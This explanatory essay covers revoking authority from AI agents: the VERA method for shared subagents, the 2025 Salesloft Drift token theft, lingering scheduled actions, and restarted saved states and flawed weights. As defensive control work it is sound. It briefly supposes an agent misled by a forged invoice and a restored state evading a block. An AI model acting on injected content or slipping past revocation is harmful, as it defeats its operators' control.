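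Both remedies are reliable when every subagent has one parent, but several agents can share a specialist subagent. Suppose Alice's `inv-017` and Bob's `inv-030` both let the checker `inv-025` read a supplier's orders, and the checker uses a translation agent at an outside firm. When Alice's task ends, the company withdraws her delegation. If it cancels everything below `inv-017`, the checker and the translation agent stop in the middle of Bob's work, even though his delegation is still valid.

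A company can also stop too few instances. If Alice were the only one who had delegated to the checker, the checker and the translator should both stop. But a company that traces delegations only through its own records would stop the checker and leave the translator running.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result with a graph in which each agent is a point and each delegation an arrow. An agent is reachable if a path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. If *G* is the graph and *e* the delegation that someone withdraws, the agents that should lose their authority are

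*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

The system lists the reachable agents, removes the withdrawn delegation, lists the reachable agents again and stops any that are missing from the second list. After Alice's withdrawal, the checker is still reachable through Bob, so no agent below `inv-017` on that branch has to stop.

The system has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If Alice and Bob both withdraw and the system calculates each case separately, it finds each time that the checker still has another parent, so it stops no agents even though the checker has no parent left. In random graphs, calculating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of nearly 40,000 cases.

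VERA (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents) also produces signed evidence, so the translation firm can check which agents have lost authority without contacting a central server. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the evidence took just under half a second. A service would do this once per revocation, not at every call.

To test VERA, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. They then withdrew delegations one at a time from the recorded graphs, 1,960 in all:

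| Rule | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | None |
| Stop everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid parent |
| Follow delegations only within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that should have crossed to another organisation |

VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because VERA computes the same definition that the test uses as the right answer. The other two rules' errors are more informative, but Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, and the 20 repetitions added no new graphs. Applications by other developers provide better evidence that shared agents occur in practice. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 such LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a node with several parents. The graphs show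 what the programs could do, but they don't show how often revocations happen.

VERA determines which agents to stop but doesn't deliver the revocation. Liu and colleagues estimate that a revoked agent can still make *v*(TTL + δ) calls, where *v* is its rate of calls, TTL is how long a service relies on stored permission, and δ is how long the revocation takes to arrive. At one call every two seconds, with five minutes of stored permission and one minute for delivery, the agent can make 180 more calls.

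The definition also assumes that any one parent is enough. A payment that needs two approvals should stop when either approver withdraws, so it needs a different rule. The company also has to apply VERA to each permission separately. Otherwise, Bob's delegation to read orders could preserve a right to pay that only Alice granted. The method works better when a parent no longer needs a subagent than when the parent has gone wrong. If a forged invoice misled `inv-017`, the shared checker may have read the same text and carried it into Bob's work. The company should then stop the checker, even if others have delegated to it.

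### The Drift revocation of August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use each customer's account at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account at the code-hosting service GitHub between March and June 2025 and later obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

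*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the theft of customers' data from 8 August to at least 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is an upper estimate of the victims rather than a confirmed count.

The companies involved cut off access in stages:

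| Date | What they cut off | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | All Drift access and refresh tokens for Salesforce | Every customer's connection between Drift and Salesforce, until an administrator logged in again |
| 28 August | Tokens for Drift Email, and all Salesloft connections to Salesforce | Drift's link to Google email accounts, and the exchange of data between Salesforce and Salesloft's other products |
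| 5 September | Drift itself | The chat agent on customers' websites, and all other Drift features |

According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), the revocation on 20 August ended the intruders' access to Salesforce through the Drift app. But it came twelve days after the theft began. Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because the intruders also had refresh tokens.

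The revocation also covered only one service. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruders had used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens too. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft couldn't cancel these keys, so it asked customers to revoke them at each service. Customers could also cut Drift off themselves, as Workday did when it disconnected the app and invalidated its tokens after learning of the problem on 23 August.

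In the widest cut, Salesforce disabled every Salesloft connection on 28 August, as the news site Salesforce Ben reported, although Salesloft had found no sign of malicious activity in connections other than Drift's. Sales staff could still make calls, send emails and book meetings, but Salesloft no longer recorded them in Salesforce, and its forecasts became stale or unavailable. Salesloft's other AI agents kept working with data from the last update. Salesforce restored all the connections except Drift's on 7 September, according to Salesforce Ben. Drift's chat and reporting returned on 16 September, and some of its connections to other services took longer.

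Salesforce's decision was reasonable given what it knew, since the intrusion had just turned out to be larger than Google first thought. It also hurt customers who had never installed Drift. A narrower cutoff would have required evidence that Salesloft's systems were separate from Drift's, and the security firm Mandiant didn't finish verifying that until September.

Salesloft published the network addresses that legitimate Drift traffic came from. A customer that had set Salesforce to accept Drift's tokens only from those addresses would probably have blocked the theft before anyone revoked a token.

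Revoking access could not get the data back. The intruders searched it for passwords and for keys to other systems, so customers also had to find and replace every credential anyone had typed into a support ticket.

### Work already under way

An agent's work can continue after a company cancels every token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives three ways this happens. The agent may have used its token to obtain another one, start a long-running job, or prepare an operation that the service later completes without checking the token again. For example, `inv-020` might have scheduled a payment for six o'clock on Friday evening. If the payment system checked the agent's authority only when it accepted the order, the payment would still go out, even if the token was cancelled at 9:08.

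The paper proposes tracing everything that descends from the original grant, including jobs and accepted operations. An expired token counts as closed, but a scheduled payment stays open until it finishes or someone cancels it. If the payment system accepted an order but the confirmation never arrived, the outcome is unknown. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying such an action may repeat it, so the administrator should ask the bank before cancelling or resending anything. The company has stopped the task only when nothing remains open or unknown.

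Some services can't report on their pending jobs, so a task that used one may stay "unknown" indefinitely. This is inconvenient but less misleading than showing a green tick because the first token has expired.

### What a retired agent leaves behind

An agent that has worked for months may own documents, scheduled reports, cloud machines and accounts at other services. Carleton notes that these need a plan for who takes them over, which the draft leaves to others. If the company deletes the agent's account before transferring what it owns, a spreadsheet that six people use may disappear or be left with no owner who can change its permissions. A forgotten cloud machine keeps running up charges, and any key stored on it keeps working.

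When a company creates an agent, it should name a person to inherit the agent's resources and keep a list of what the agent acquires. At retirement, that person transfers the documents, closes the accounts and replaces any keys the agent created. The company should delete the agent's identity only after this is done. An agent that makes payments and exists for ten minutes can have a simpler rule: it can't own anything that outlasts its task.

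**Saved states** are harder to retire because they hold no active credentials and look harmless. Suppose the company blocks `inv-017` after a forged invoice misleads it, but keeps the state the platform saved at 9:02. If someone restarts the agent from that state next week, the attester accepts it as a legitimate new process and issues it a new name and key. The block on `inv-017` doesn't apply, and the restarted instance still treats the forged invoice as genuine.

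The platform should record which saved states came from a blocked instance, including those of its copies and subagents, and refuse to start them for ordinary work. It needn't delete them all, since an investigator may want to rerun one without access to real payments. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes a more general system that gives authority to a population as a whole, so replacements, copies and restored versions share one allocation instead of each starting with a new one. In Alice's case, a restarted payer couldn't spend the 1,200 euros for Keller Paper again, because the money had already been spent from the shared allocation. However, this wouldn't remove a false belief from the agent's context.

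**A flaw in the weights** remains after any action against a single instance. Suppose the model reads the tax number as the amount on invoices with an unusual layout, which make up one in 3,000. At 300 invoices a day, the error occurs about every ten days. Each time, the company could trace the payment to the right instance, revoke its credentials within seconds and find nothing wrong with the others, but the next session would start from the same weights and have the same flaw.

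The company has to act on the model version instead, but it needn't stop all 40 instances. It could refuse payments from any agent on that version while the readers and checkers continue, or require a person to confirm amounts until a corrected model arrives. Such a rule depends on the platform's own report of which model each instance uses. The company could also go back to an older version, though that may have flaws that the new one fixed.

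Other companies that use the same weights have the flaw too, but Alice's company's access records don't cover them. If the model runs only on its maker's servers, the maker can correct or withdraw it for everyone. If people have downloaded the weights, the maker can publish a warning and a new version, but each operator decides whether to install it.
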